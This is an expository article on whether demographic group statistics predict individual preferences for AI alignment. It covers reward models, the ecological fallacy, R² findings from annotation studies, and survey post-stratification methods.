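# Group-level statistics as proxies for individual preferences in AI alignment

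## What a group statistic can and cannot say about one person

Developers who want an AI system to serve a person's values often know very little about that person. A common substitute is a group statistic, a figure that describes many people together, such as the share of a country's adults who hold a view. The developer finds out what people of the same age, country, gender or politics tend to prefer, and the system uses the answer as a guess about the user. The statistic is then a proxy, a measured stand-in for the user's own preferences, which nobody has measured. Sociologists and epidemiologists debated this kind of substitution long before language models existed, and much of what they learned applies here.

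Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant, in her first message to it, whether she should take in her ageing father or move him to a care home. Facts alone can't settle this, because good advice depends on how she weighs duty to a parent against the life she has built for herself, and she has mentioned neither. The assistant has only her age and country, from the sign-up form. Surveys may well show that people of her age in her country tend to favour taking a parent in. Should the assistant favour that option when it advises her?

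The alignment target is whatever developers train or prompt a system to satisfy, which could be this woman's preferences, those of a group, or an average over everyone who supplied data. The pooled average tends to become the target by default because of how developers usually train assistants. They collect preference data by having people look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts those judgements and gives any answer a score, and train the assistant towards answers that score highly. If the records leave out who made each comparison, the reward model can only learn the overall preference of the whole pool. Suppose 54% of raters prefer the answer that recommends taking the father in. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the gap between two scores equal to the log of the odds that raters prefer one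 answer to the other, here ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. This small gap fairly reflects the divided opinion, but an assistant that simply picks the higher-scoring answer will recommend the same thing to everybody, including people who side with the 46%.

Group data look like an improvement on that, and developers use them for mostly practical reasons. A new user has no history. Established users rate few answers, and hardly any of those ratings are relevant to the question at hand. National surveys already exist and cost little to reuse. Group data also help with privacy, since an age bracket takes one field on a form, while a record of someone's past choices means storing many private conversations. In *Expeditie Robinson*, an essay on the history of the problem, Starmans (2018) remarks that ethics and privacy often make group-level analysis indispensable even in the age of data science.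 None of these reasons is evidence that the resulting guesses are accurate.

### Three uses that need different evidence

Group statistics have at least three uses, and evidence that supports one use can provide almost no support for another. People nonetheless defend and attack these statistics as though they had a single use.

The system needs a default response for the woman with the ageing father because it doesn't know her and has only two labels to go on. Using those labels should be compared with what the system would do without them, which is to give the pooled-average answer, lay out both options, or ask her something. We therefore need to know how often a guess from the labels is right for people in her position, and how much a wrong guess harms them. Here a wrong guess could do a lot of harm and asking takes little effort, which is already a reason not to rely very heavily on the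 labels.

Six months later she has asked forty questions and has mentioned that she moved abroad partly to get away from her family. The system is now personalising to a known user, so evidence that her age group leans one way no longer helps much. The developer has to show that the label improves the system's guess beyond what she has already said, and a label that was useful on the first day can easily add nothing by this point.

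The third use is to represent a group as a whole. A city council might ask a model how its older residents would react to a change in care policy. The council needs the right proportions of opinion, including dissenters, rather than any one resident's preference. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tests roughly this. It uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to compare the spread of answers from nine language models with the spread among the public and within 60 demographic groups. It separates the models' default answers, given only the question, from their answers after a prompt that described a group. Its alignment score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two spreads of answers match perfectly. The score has meaning only once somebody specifies whose answers to match, since no model can match both Democrats and Republicans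 on abortion.

One of their results illustrates failure at this third use. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. It reproduced the dominant opinion of certain groups and left out everyone in them who disagreed. The model is long obsolete, so the figure doesn't describe current systems, but a system can still get a group's majority opinion right and its proportions badly wrong.

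### What a 20-point gap is worth

In an invented example, equal numbers of older and younger users choose between two options. Sixty percent of older users and 40% of younger users favour option X, which is taking the parent in.

Without the label, half of all users favour X and any guess is right 50% of the time. With the label, the best the system can do is guess X for every older user and the alternative for every younger one, and it is then right 60% of the time. That is a real gain. Over a million users, 100,000 more people get a correct guess. It also leaves 400,000 people with a wrong one, four in every ten, and the errors do not fall at random: they land on exactly the people who differ from their own group. (Whether the system also wrongs those people is a moral question, and arithmetic cannot answer it.)

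The same facts look different in terms of variance. Score each person 1 if they favour X and 0 if they don't. The overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This splits into two parts:

- Between-group variance comes from the distance between each group's average and the overall average. Both groups sit 0.1 away, so it is 0.1² = 0.01.
- Within-group variance comes from differences among members of the same group. It is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in each.

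Dividing the between-group variance by the total variance gives the share of variance that group membership explains, R² = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The other 96% of the variance is among people in the same group.

The same data give a 20-point gap, which would make a newspaper headline, and an R² of 0.04, which would lead many analysts to drop the variable. It seems wrong to treat either as the true size of the effect, since knowing the label raises accuracy by ten points but leaves nearly all the disagreement unexplained. Two users drawn at random from the same group agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 48% for two users from different groups, so belonging to the same group is almost no evidence that two people want the same thing. Only measurement can show how much better real labels do on real questions.

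The right way to use the 60% figure also depends on the task. To guess for one older user, the system should pick X every time, which is right 60% of the time. But a model that always answers X on behalf of older users as a group wrongly implies that they all agree. On a two-option question like this one, it would score 0.6 on the measure that Santurkar and colleagues use, while a model that answers X in 60% of its replies would score a perfect 1. If that second model advised individuals by drawing its answers in the same proportions, it would be right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A system can use the 60% figure to represent the group or to guess about its members, but tuning it for one makes it worse at the other, so its developers have to decide which they want. The figure adds nothing when a user has already said she wants her father to live with her. When there is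 little evidence of a user's own preference, the group figure can still count for something, but its weight should shrink as that evidence grows.

### The ecological fallacy

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows how older users answer, which requires a survey that records age and answer for the same people. Sometimes the developer knows only how old each region's population is and how each region as a whole answers. A developer who infers the individual pattern from the regional one commits the ecological fallacy, which means inferring how individuals behave from relations that hold only between groups.

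A correlation across groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. The standard demonstration is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy. The correlation was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across the Census Bureau's nine divisions. Among individuals aged ten and over, however, the correlation was +0.118, with 1.3 million of 13.2 million foreign-born residents illiterate (9.9%), against 2.6 million of 84.1 million native-born residents (3.1%). Anybody with only the state and division figures would wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than the native-born. The signs differed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

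The same thing can happen to the running example without changing a single person's opinion. Split the users between two regions of 1,000 people each:

| | Older users | Older who favour X | Younger users | Younger who favour X | All who favour X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 600 |
| South | 600 | 300 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Both regions | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |

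The bottom row is the 60/40 split from before. Within each region, support for X is 25 points higher among older users than younger ones (75% against 50% in the North, 50% against 25% in the South). But if we keep only the regional totals, we see that the South has more older people and less support for X. A straight line through the two regions would put support at 0% in a population made up entirely of older people and 100% in one made up entirely of younger people.

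More careful analysis of the same totals would not help much. Robinson explained that a table's row and column totals do not determine the numbers in its cells, so many individual patterns fit the same totals. In this example, the totals allow support among older users to be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two levels. Rearranged, it reads:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

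Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r_e is the correlation between the area averages, and r_w is the average correlation among individuals within areas. Each η² is the share of a variable's variance that lies between areas. In the example, both shares are 0.04, and the relation becomes 0.2 = 0.04 × (−1) + 0.96 × 0.25. The correlation between the area averages is −1, the strongest possible, but its weight is only 0.04.

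Even when a group-level correlation has the same sign as the individual one, it usually differs in size. In Robinson's other case, race and illiteracy, the correlation was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. Averaging removes the scatter among people who live in the same place, and averaging over bigger areas tends to remove more of it. National averages can therefore follow a clear pattern even when individuals vary widely around it.

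Group correlations can mislead about individuals' preferences and attitudes, just as they can about literacy. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychological studies that used nations as their units, reports a correlation of −0.50 between religion and life satisfaction across nations, whereas meta-analyses of individuals find a positive correlation. An article from Harvard Medical School describes a similar reversal in votes for George Wallace, the segregationist who ran for US president in 1968. He took a higher share of the vote in regions with more Black residents, but surveys showed that Black people were less likely to vote for him. The likely explanation is that other voters supported Wallace more often where they had more Black neighbours. A system that learned from the regional totals would have wrongly inferred that Black users were more likely to support him.

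Starmans reports that in 2011 the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis found several small errors in Robinson's article and reran the analysis. Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for the immigrant example, and the state correlation should be −0.46, not −0.53. The corrected figure still has the opposite sign from the individual-level correlation, and Starmans judges that the errors don't weaken Robinson's argument.

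*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) is a more substantial challenge to what people took Robinson to have proved. It reanalyses the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of the person and the state together. Illiteracy varied between states by more than the mix of residents could explain, and state laws that segregated schooling had strong effects, strongest for Black residents. Once the model accounted for differences between states, the individual-level links between illiteracy and race or birthplace weakened considerably. Alongside the ecological fallacy, Subramanian and colleagues warn of an "individualistic fallacy", which is studying people as though where they live made no difference. Robinson's warning about inference still holds, but these findings complicate the idea that a label has one meaning. "Older" in the example predicts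 75% support in the North and 50% in the South, so the overall 60% is wrong for both. For the woman asking about her father, age and country together may provide information that neither provides alone.

Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, thinks totals alone are enough only in very rare situations. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, formally state the conditions for estimating group averages from aggregate data. They compare the task to causal inference because a credible estimate has to control for confounders. The conditions fail in common cases. In the example, the confounder is whatever makes Northerners of both ages 25 points more supportive of X, and two regional totals give no way to control for it.

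### A weak predictor is a different problem

Critics of demographic personalisation sometimes call any inference from a group average to a person an "ecological fallacy". This conflates two complaints that have different remedies.

Suppose the 60% comes from a good survey that recorded age and answer for the same people, and suppose those people resemble the system's users. Then an older user about whom nothing else is known really does favour X with probability 0.6. Nobody has committed a fallacy by saying so. The number is valid and weak. A developer who has only regional totals needs individual-level data, and more totals of the same sort won't do. A developer who already has the individual-level survey needs something more informative than age, and the obvious candidate is what the user says herself. (It is also possible to take the valid 60% and announce that she is older and therefore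 favours X. This is a cruder mistake, and no improvement in the data would prevent it.)

Even Robinson's corrected, individual-level association between foreign birth and illiteracy is weak. In 1930, foreign-born residents were three times as likely to be illiterate as native-born residents, but the correlation was 0.118, which gives an R² of about 0.014. Since nine in ten foreign-born residents could read, the best guess about any one of them was "literate", the same as for the native-born, so knowing where someone was born would not have changed the guess.

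People also confuse the two complaints in medicine. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* reports that the phrase has become shorthand for general doubts about area-level measures, and that some papers list it as a limitation even though they modeled individual patients' outcomes.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information helps a machine learning model predict how particular people label online comments as toxic or not. The data covered 5,002 people, with about 22 ratings each, and included each person's gender, age, education and sexual orientation. The baseline model gave every rater a separate output layer on top of a shared language model. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, and a third added the same layers after shuffling people between groups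 at random. For men, the accuracy score (macro F1, out of 100) was 68.0 for the baseline, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones. No difference was statistically significant, for men or for any other group tested.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues involves no ecological inference, since the labels and ratings came from the same people. They don't accuse earlier work of the fallacy, and they grant that group attributes can still help as base rates. Their experiment tested whether a label adds anything once a model has learned from a person's own ratings. For these four attributes, with a small language model that is now dated, they detected no benefit. They did not test whether a label helps when nothing else is known about the person, which is the situation of the woman sending her first message.

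## Measuring how much group membership predicts

Before developers adjust a model's responses to a user's age or country, they should check how much such labels predict about people's own answers. They can do this with a regression on data from people who supplied both their labels and their answers, without using a language model.

### The regression

Most of the available data comes from annotation, in which researchers ask people to judge short texts, for example by rating how toxic an online comment is from 1 to 5. A rating depends on the comment as well as the rater. Some comments strike nearly everybody as vile, and if older raters happened to see more of those, a comparison of averages would wrongly make older people look easily offended. A mixed-effects regression deals with this by giving each text its own baseline:

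y_ij = β₀ + β·x_j + u_i + e_ij

Here y_ij is person j's rating of text i, and x_j is the list of that person's labels. β is how far each label moves a rating on average. The term u_i, called a random intercept, is how far text i sits above or below the average text for everyone, and e_ij is whatever remains. The variance of the ratings then splits into V_labels, V_text and V_rest, which gives two versions of R²:

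- Marginal R² is V_labels divided by the total variance, so it measures what the labels explain alone.
- Conditional R² is (V_labels + V_text) divided by the total variance, so it measures what the labels and the text explain together.

Leaving out the text baselines can change whether a group label appears to predict annotations. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compares a regression without them to a mixed-effects regression on the same annotated tweets. Tweet content was the main source of variation, and gender had no significant effect once the model allowed for differences between tweets and languages.

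### What the labels explained

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, ran this regression on ten sets of annotations and, for comparison, on votes in the 2012 US presidential election. The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last column is the labels' share of the variance divided by the share the text doesn't explain.

| What people judged | Information about each person | Labels alone (marginal R²) | Labels and text (conditional R²) | Labels' share of disagreement about the same text |
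|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of actions, mostly US raters | Demographics | 0.097 | 0.432 | 0.15 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 0.106 | 0.349 | 0.14 |
| Social bias in posts | Demographics | 0.031 | 0.758 | 0.11 |
| Irony | Demographics | 0.091 | 0.289 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 0.045 | 0.611 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 0.036 | 0.329 | 0.05 |
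| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 0.029 | 0.319 | 0.04 |
| Toxicity, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.017 | 0.432 | 0.03 |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 0.014 | 0.454 | 0.03 |
| Acceptability of actions, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.01 |
| Presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 0.719 | – | 0.72 |

People usually quote the marginal figures. These are below 10% in Hu and Collier's abstract and between 1.4% and 10.6% in their text, but the table starts at 0.5%. In all three versions, the labels explain little of the variance. For ratings of how polite emails are, the labels account for 1.4% of the variance and the email accounts for another 44%. The remaining variance, more than half, is from people with the same labels rating the same email differently.

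The last column is arguably the fairer measure for personalisation. When everyone agrees that one comment is ruder than another, the difference between the comments adds to the total variance but gives a developer no information about how two users differ. The last column is also the only one that can sensibly be compared with the vote, because every voter answered the same question and so no variance came from differences between texts. By this measure, the labels explain between 1% and 15% of the disagreement, which is more than the marginal figures suggest but still small.

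A low R² can also mean that the researchers didn't collect the right labels. The R² was far lower for the volunteers who judged the acceptability of actions than for the mostly American raters, even though the volunteers came from 87 countries. But the volunteers' dataset also had little information about each person.

The most predictive demographic variable depends on the task. Hu and Collier removed one variable at a time and recorded how much R² fell, using a sample of 600 instances from each of four datasets. For toxic comments, removing race lowered R² the most (0.024), followed by LGBTQ status and political affiliation, while age and gender accounted for about 0.004 each. The largest drop came from age for polite emails (0.019) and from country of residence for irony (0.027). This ordering would be hard to guess in advance, and a developer who has only age and country may have useful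 variables for one task but not another.

Small samples can inflate R². The marginal R² was 0.106 in the full toxicity dataset but 0.20 in the sample of 600, probably because the regression had fifteen variables, enough to fit chance patterns in a sample that small. Measuring R² on people whose answers were not used to fit the regression avoids this problem.

### Why votes look so predictable

The regression behind the 0.719 figure included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so the figure doesn't show that demographics alone predict political choices very well. A person's stated political attitudes are already individual evidence, meaning something she herself has said, chosen or rated.

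Demographics alone predict less. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, trained models on only the demographic labels in US opinion surveys from 1952 to 2020, and these models predicted 63.9% of two-party vote choices correctly. This is close to the invented example in which age alone was right 60% of the time. If the labels split an evenly divided electorate into two groups of equal size, 63.9% accuracy would correspond to an R² of about 0.08. The R² would be higher if the labels predicted some voters' choices almost perfectly and others' no better than chance. So most of the gap between 0.719 and the annotation figures probably comes from the attitudes and behaviour.

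Hu and Collier suggest that the figure is high partly because of polarisation, since American voters increasingly act in line with their in-groups. But Kim and Zilinsky found that the predictive power of demographics was surprisingly stable over those seven decades. Polarisation may have made party and ideology more predictive without doing the same for age or race.

Political questions also vary a lot in how well personal variables predict the answers. Hu and Collier took 21 questions from the same election survey and regressed 600 people's answers on a fixed set of personal variables, which again included more than demographics. R² was 0.66 for approval of the president's handling of the economy and 0.58 for his handling of foreign relations, but only 0.24 for whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt and 0.22 for immigration status checks. The best-predicted questions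 ask people, more or less openly, which political side they are on. Survey wording probably also makes answers easier to predict, because professionals write and test the questions to remove ambiguity, whereas a sarcastic tweet can be read in several ways.

### Predicting people the model has never seen

The 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues left open whether group labels help predict the ratings of people the model wasn't trained on. A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tests this by further training Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text. The study pools five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of AI conversations, with 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people in the US.

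One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times from different random starts to detect small differences.

When the test used new texts but familiar raters, the labels improved predictions on all five tasks. The ID number improved them much more, and adding the labels to the ID made no substantial difference. When the raters were new to the model, as a user is to an assistant reading their first message, the labels barely improved predictions over the text alone.

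Among familiar raters, the researchers found that the labels mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of labels was unique in the test set, rather than for people whose combination was common. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her labels work as an ID number, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. A developer who tests the model on new texts but not on new raters could easily mistake this improvement for knowledge about groups.

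"Negligible" may understate small but real group differences, because the score counted only whether the model picked the right category, usually one of five. A label that shifts ratings by a tenth of a point rarely changes which category is the best guess, so it would hardly affect the score. The safety data also came from only 104 raters, which is very few for learning how combinations of four labels behave. The 2025 study notes that Fleisig and colleagues, in 2023, predicted individual ratings better from demographics than from IDs, and that the IDs did worse than text alone. Nobody has explained the conflict, though differences in the data or the model design could account for it.

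### What else moves the answers

If group labels explain so little, other factors must explain the rest. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) looks for them in about 220,000 annotations from five datasets on offensive language. It uses a slightly different outcome, which is whether a language model's label for a text matched the label a given person had chosen. The models, such as GPT-4o mini, are old by now, but most of the lesson is about the human annotators.

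A regression on gender, ethnicity and the source dataset had a pseudo-R² (a rough equivalent of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.015. It rose to 0.213 after they added the person's own label and these confounders:

- The difficulty of the text, which is higher when its raters spread their labels more evenly across the options.
- The rater's sensitivity, which is their rank among everyone who rated the same text, from least to most offended.
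- The rater's agreement with their group, which is how close their label was to the average for their gender or ethnicity.

The jump is less impressive as prediction than it looks. Sensitivity and agreement are both calculated using the label the person gave, so a developer can't know them for a new user. The comparison does show that apparent group differences can come from who received which texts, and from a few unusually touchy or tolerant raters in a small group.

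That helps explain why published findings about groups contradict each other. The models matched women's ratings more closely than men's in four of the datasets, and men's more closely in the fifth. But they agreed less with Black raters than with White raters in all five, and this gap remained after controlling for the confounders. A label can therefore have a tiny R² and still mark a group that a system consistently serves worse. Such a gap hardly helps in guessing one person's answer, but it is very important to anyone checking how a system treats groups.

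Ratings of offensive posts may also understate how much judgments depend on the individual. There is some evidence that when people choose between two outputs, as they do for preference data, their choices vary more with the reader than with the outputs being compared. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) analyses votes on pairs of stories, one from a reasoning model and one from a base model, with a separate baseline for each reader and each pair. Differences between readers exceeded differences between pairs in 12 of 18 comparisons, though in six of the 18 the estimated difference between pairs was exactly zero, which can be a sign of too little data. A reader's baseline may have nothing to do with demographics.

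### Does a low R² make a label useless?

One reason to distrust a low R² is that Hu and Collier's regressions are linear and ignore interactions. They assume that being older shifts a rating by the same amount for men and women, and for every text. Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline because of these assumptions.

However, methods that can detect interactions between labels have not predicted much better than those that omit them. Kim and Zilinsky used tree-based machine learning, which picks up such interactions automatically, and it predicted votes about as well as ordinary logistic regression. The language model in the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues received the text and all four labels together, so it could in principle have learned that age matters for sarcasm but not for insults. Its predictions for new raters still barely improved. Omitting interactions may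 well hide some effects, but probably not a large general one.

People also disagree with their own earlier ratings, which limits the accuracy of every predictor. The usual way to measure this is test–retest, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes as giving annotators some of the same items again after a delay. If a rating is a stable opinion plus noise that differs each time, the correlation between the two rounds equals the stable share of the variance. R² cannot exceed that share, whatever facts about the person are used as predictors.

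The amount of noise seems to vary. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time, and each person's first and second scores correlated only moderately. In the second round, they agreed with each other (0.678) more closely than either agreed with their own earlier scores. The researchers had picked many of the texts because the two annotators disagreed about them at first, so these results probably overstate the noise. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw the same pair of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

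Even on the pessimistic assumption that half of the disagreement about the same text is noise, the labels would account for less than a third of the stable disagreement. Their share would be double the figure in the last column of the table, rising from about 0.15 to 0.29 in the best case and from 0.025 to 0.05 for the politeness of emails. Noise equally limits what a system can learn from a user's own ratings, so it gives no special reason to prefer labels.

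The most serious problem is that an average can hide a few questions on which the label strongly predicts answers. Suppose two groups of equal size answer 100 questions. On 95 of them, both groups split 50/50. On the other five, 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour option X. For those five questions, the label has an R² of 0.36, and guessing from it is correct 80% of the time. But over all 100 questions, the groups' average support for X differs by only three points (51.5% against 48.5%), and a regression with one fixed effect for the label would have an R² of about 0.001. If the group difference ran in opposite directions on different questions, the effects could cancel completely.

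Something like this happens with real annotations. Both studies by Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Goyal and colleagues that LGBTQ raters tend to judge homophobic content as more toxic. In the 2023 study, Orlikowski and colleagues concede that their dataset used a broad notion of toxicity, and they expect group information to help more when the comments are about the groups in question. They also tested only one attribute at a time, and being a man may mean something different at different levels of education.

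One fix is to let the effect of a demographic label depend on the content. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) does this by multiplying each word's weight in a comment by an indicator for each demographic category, so that a classifier can learn that a word matters more to some raters than to others. This creates a huge number of features and needs a lot of data. A developer with a short list of important questions can more simply run the regression separately on each one, and trust the overall R² only for questions that resemble the average.

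### What people ask chat models

How much a label helps an assistant depends on which of these questions its users ask. The PRISM dataset is unusually helpful here because it links each conversation to a detailed profile of the person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants from 75 countries, who filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial.

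Left to themselves, people tended towards popular culture, recipes and travel. Abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up mostly when the instructions invited controversy. The larger and more recent study by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, let all of its 23,404 British and American participants choose their own topics. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. Health was the most common subject (12.9%), ahead of sports and technology. Very few of these requests can resemble a question about the president's record, which is the sort of thing that group membership predicts best. (Paid participants may of course ask different things from ordinary users.)

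Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test whether identity predicts what people ask about. They grouped 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and regressed each topic on gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance would produce 1%. For instance, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But among small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

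Model preferences differ between groups. In PRISM, one model rose seven places among participants in Africa and another fell seven places in Asia. But the top ten also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional movement may be noise. Petrova and colleagues, who had far more data per group, found that across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

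These shifts are hard to translate into predictions about a person. Many of the lower-ranked models were so close that a slight difference in taste could move them several places. The statistical model also included an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group but none for each individual, so it doesn't measure how much people of the same age differ. PRISM suggests that they differ a lot. When several people sent essentially the same message, their preferences among the responses still differed. In the representative US sample, even the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others.

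The survey asked participants how important it is that an AI reflects their values. Their ratings spread across the whole scale, with an average of 54 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 26. They agreed much more about factual accuracy and helpfulness, so an assistant doesn't need a group label to know that people want those. None of these regressions covers whether to take in an ageing parent. Developers who want to use age and country for questions like this would have to collect answers to them and measure R² again.

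## Estimating what a group prefers

Suppose the developer has run that regression and found that age and country partly predict how people want to care for ageing parents. The assistant still needs the share of older people in this woman's country who would take a parent in. The developer can get this figure by surveying people, by training a model on answers from existing surveys, or by prompting a language model for an estimate. Each method needs less human data than the one before.

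Researchers judge all of these methods by how close the estimate comes to the group's real answers. Even a perfect estimate leaves the assistant wrong about members who disagree with their group. Estimates of 55% and 75% lead to the same default guess, but the city council needs the actual percentage.

### Surveys and post-stratification

The obvious way to find out what a group prefers is to survey some of its members, but respondents seldom have the same mix of ages, education and so on as the whole group.

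In the running example, 60% of younger people and 40% of older people favour the care home. Suppose 70% of the respondents to an online survey are young. Then 54% of the sample favours the care home (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%). But if the census shows that only 45% of adults are young, this figure is too high. Post-stratification corrects it by dividing the population into cells, here the two age groups, and weighting each cell's answer by the cell's true size:

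θ = Σ N_j θ_j / Σ N_j

N_j is the number of people in cell j, and θ_j is the share of respondents in that cell who favour the option. The corrected figure is (45 × 60% + 55 × 40%) / 100 = 49%. The correction is only five points, but it reverses which option is more popular.

To estimate the preferences of older people, the developer sums over only the cells in that group, such as older women without a degree. Survey organisations often supply the correction as a weight for each respondent. Santurkar and colleagues used such weights to calculate the group answers in OpinionQA, a dataset they built from 15 polls in Pew Research's American Trends Panel. Several methods below learn from OpinionQA or similar data, so the "true" answers they learn from are themselves estimates.

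Reweighting also makes an estimate noisier, because a small number of older respondents get large weights. If the survey in the example had 1,000 respondents, the reweighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 770 respondents with the right mix of ages.

A more serious limitation is that post-stratification assumes the people who respond resemble the people in the same cell who don't. Perhaps older people who fill in online surveys are unusually independent of their families, and 50% of them favour the care home rather than 40%. The corrected figure would then be 54.5%, and collecting more responses from similar people would only make the developer more confident in it. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the answers alone, so the best check is to include a question with a known answer, such as how people voted, and see whether the weighted sample reproduces it.

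### Filling the small cells

More detailed cells make the assumption more plausible, but each cell then has fewer respondents. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and 20 regions make 960 cells. A survey of 2,000 people would average about two respondents per cell, and many cells would have none.

Multilevel regression fills these cells by borrowing from similar ones. Instead of estimating each θ_j separately, it builds the estimate from parts that many cells share:

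logit(θ_j) = β + a_age + a_sex + a_education + a_region

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and modeling it keeps every estimated share between 0 and 1. Each a is the effect of belonging to one category, such as a region. The model treats the regional effects as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates their spread from the data. If regions hardly differ, the model pulls every regional effect close to zero. If they differ a lot, each region's estimate depends mostly on its own respondents. The developer then puts the estimated θ_j into the post-stratification formula. Statisticians call the whole procedure multilevel regression and post-stratification.

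A simplified calculation shows how strongly the estimate is pulled towards a model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts 50% support in a region, and regions typically differ from its predictions by 10 points. For a yes-or-no question, the region's own data then get a weight of about n / (n + 25), where n is the number of respondents. If the region has five respondents and four favour the option, the raw figure is 80%, but its weight is only 5/30, so the estimate is 55%. With 100 respondents and the same 80%, the weight is 100/125 and the estimate is 74%.

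This is usually a sensible compromise, since five people are very weak evidence. But it makes the estimates for groups with the fewest respondents the most like everybody else's. A small group with an unusual tradition of family care would get an ordinary estimate, with no warning in the output. Developers can test for this by deleting most of the respondents from a large cell, rerunning the regression and comparing the result with the answers that all of the cell's respondents gave.

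Surveys are slow and cost money, and the regression also needs a census table with the same categories as the questionnaire. Answers also go out of date. The latest wave of the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and family, ran from 2017 to 2022. But a survey can be fairly small if the question is narrow. A random sample of 400 older people is usually enough to estimate older people's support for an option to within five percentage points. When many users will face the same decision and a wrong default could hurt them, there seems to be little reason for a developer not to run the survey.

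### Learning from groups already surveyed

Surveying every group about every question is still impractical. Groups that answer some questions alike may answer others alike, though, so a model can learn from well-surveyed groups how answers fit together and then fill in the gaps for a new group. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Group Preference Optimization*, do this with a small neural network that sits beside a language model. It works as follows:

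1. The language model reads a survey question together with one of its answer options and turns them into a list of numbers, x. The researchers pair x with y, the share of a group that chose the option.
2. During training, the program picks a group at random, shows the small network some of the group's pairs and hides y for the rest.
3. The network predicts the hidden shares from the pairs it can see. It ignores the order of the examples.
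4. The program adjusts the network so that the true shares become more probable, then repeats the exercise with other groups and other splits. The language model itself doesn't change.
5. For a new group, the developer supplies 15 or 20 examples of its answers. The network predicts the group's answers to other questions and scales them so that the shares for each question add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 22 US groups from OpinionQA and on 14 countries. For groups the network had never seen, its estimates matched the real answers 7.1% better than the next best method in the US data and 8.4% better across countries. The next best method, which trained the language model itself to learn from examples, took about 4.7 times as long to train. Putting the same examples in a prompt made the estimates worse than giving no examples. The language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B, are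 long out of date, and current models may well use examples in a prompt much better.

Some estimates were far off, which the averages don't show. In one example about worry over climate change, the method estimated that 77% of Hindu Americans and 26% of Jewish Americans were very worried, when the survey figures were 66% and 48%. It was still far more accurate than prompting Llama2 with the group's name, which put 92% of people without a high school diploma in the "not too worried" category, compared with an actual share of 23%.

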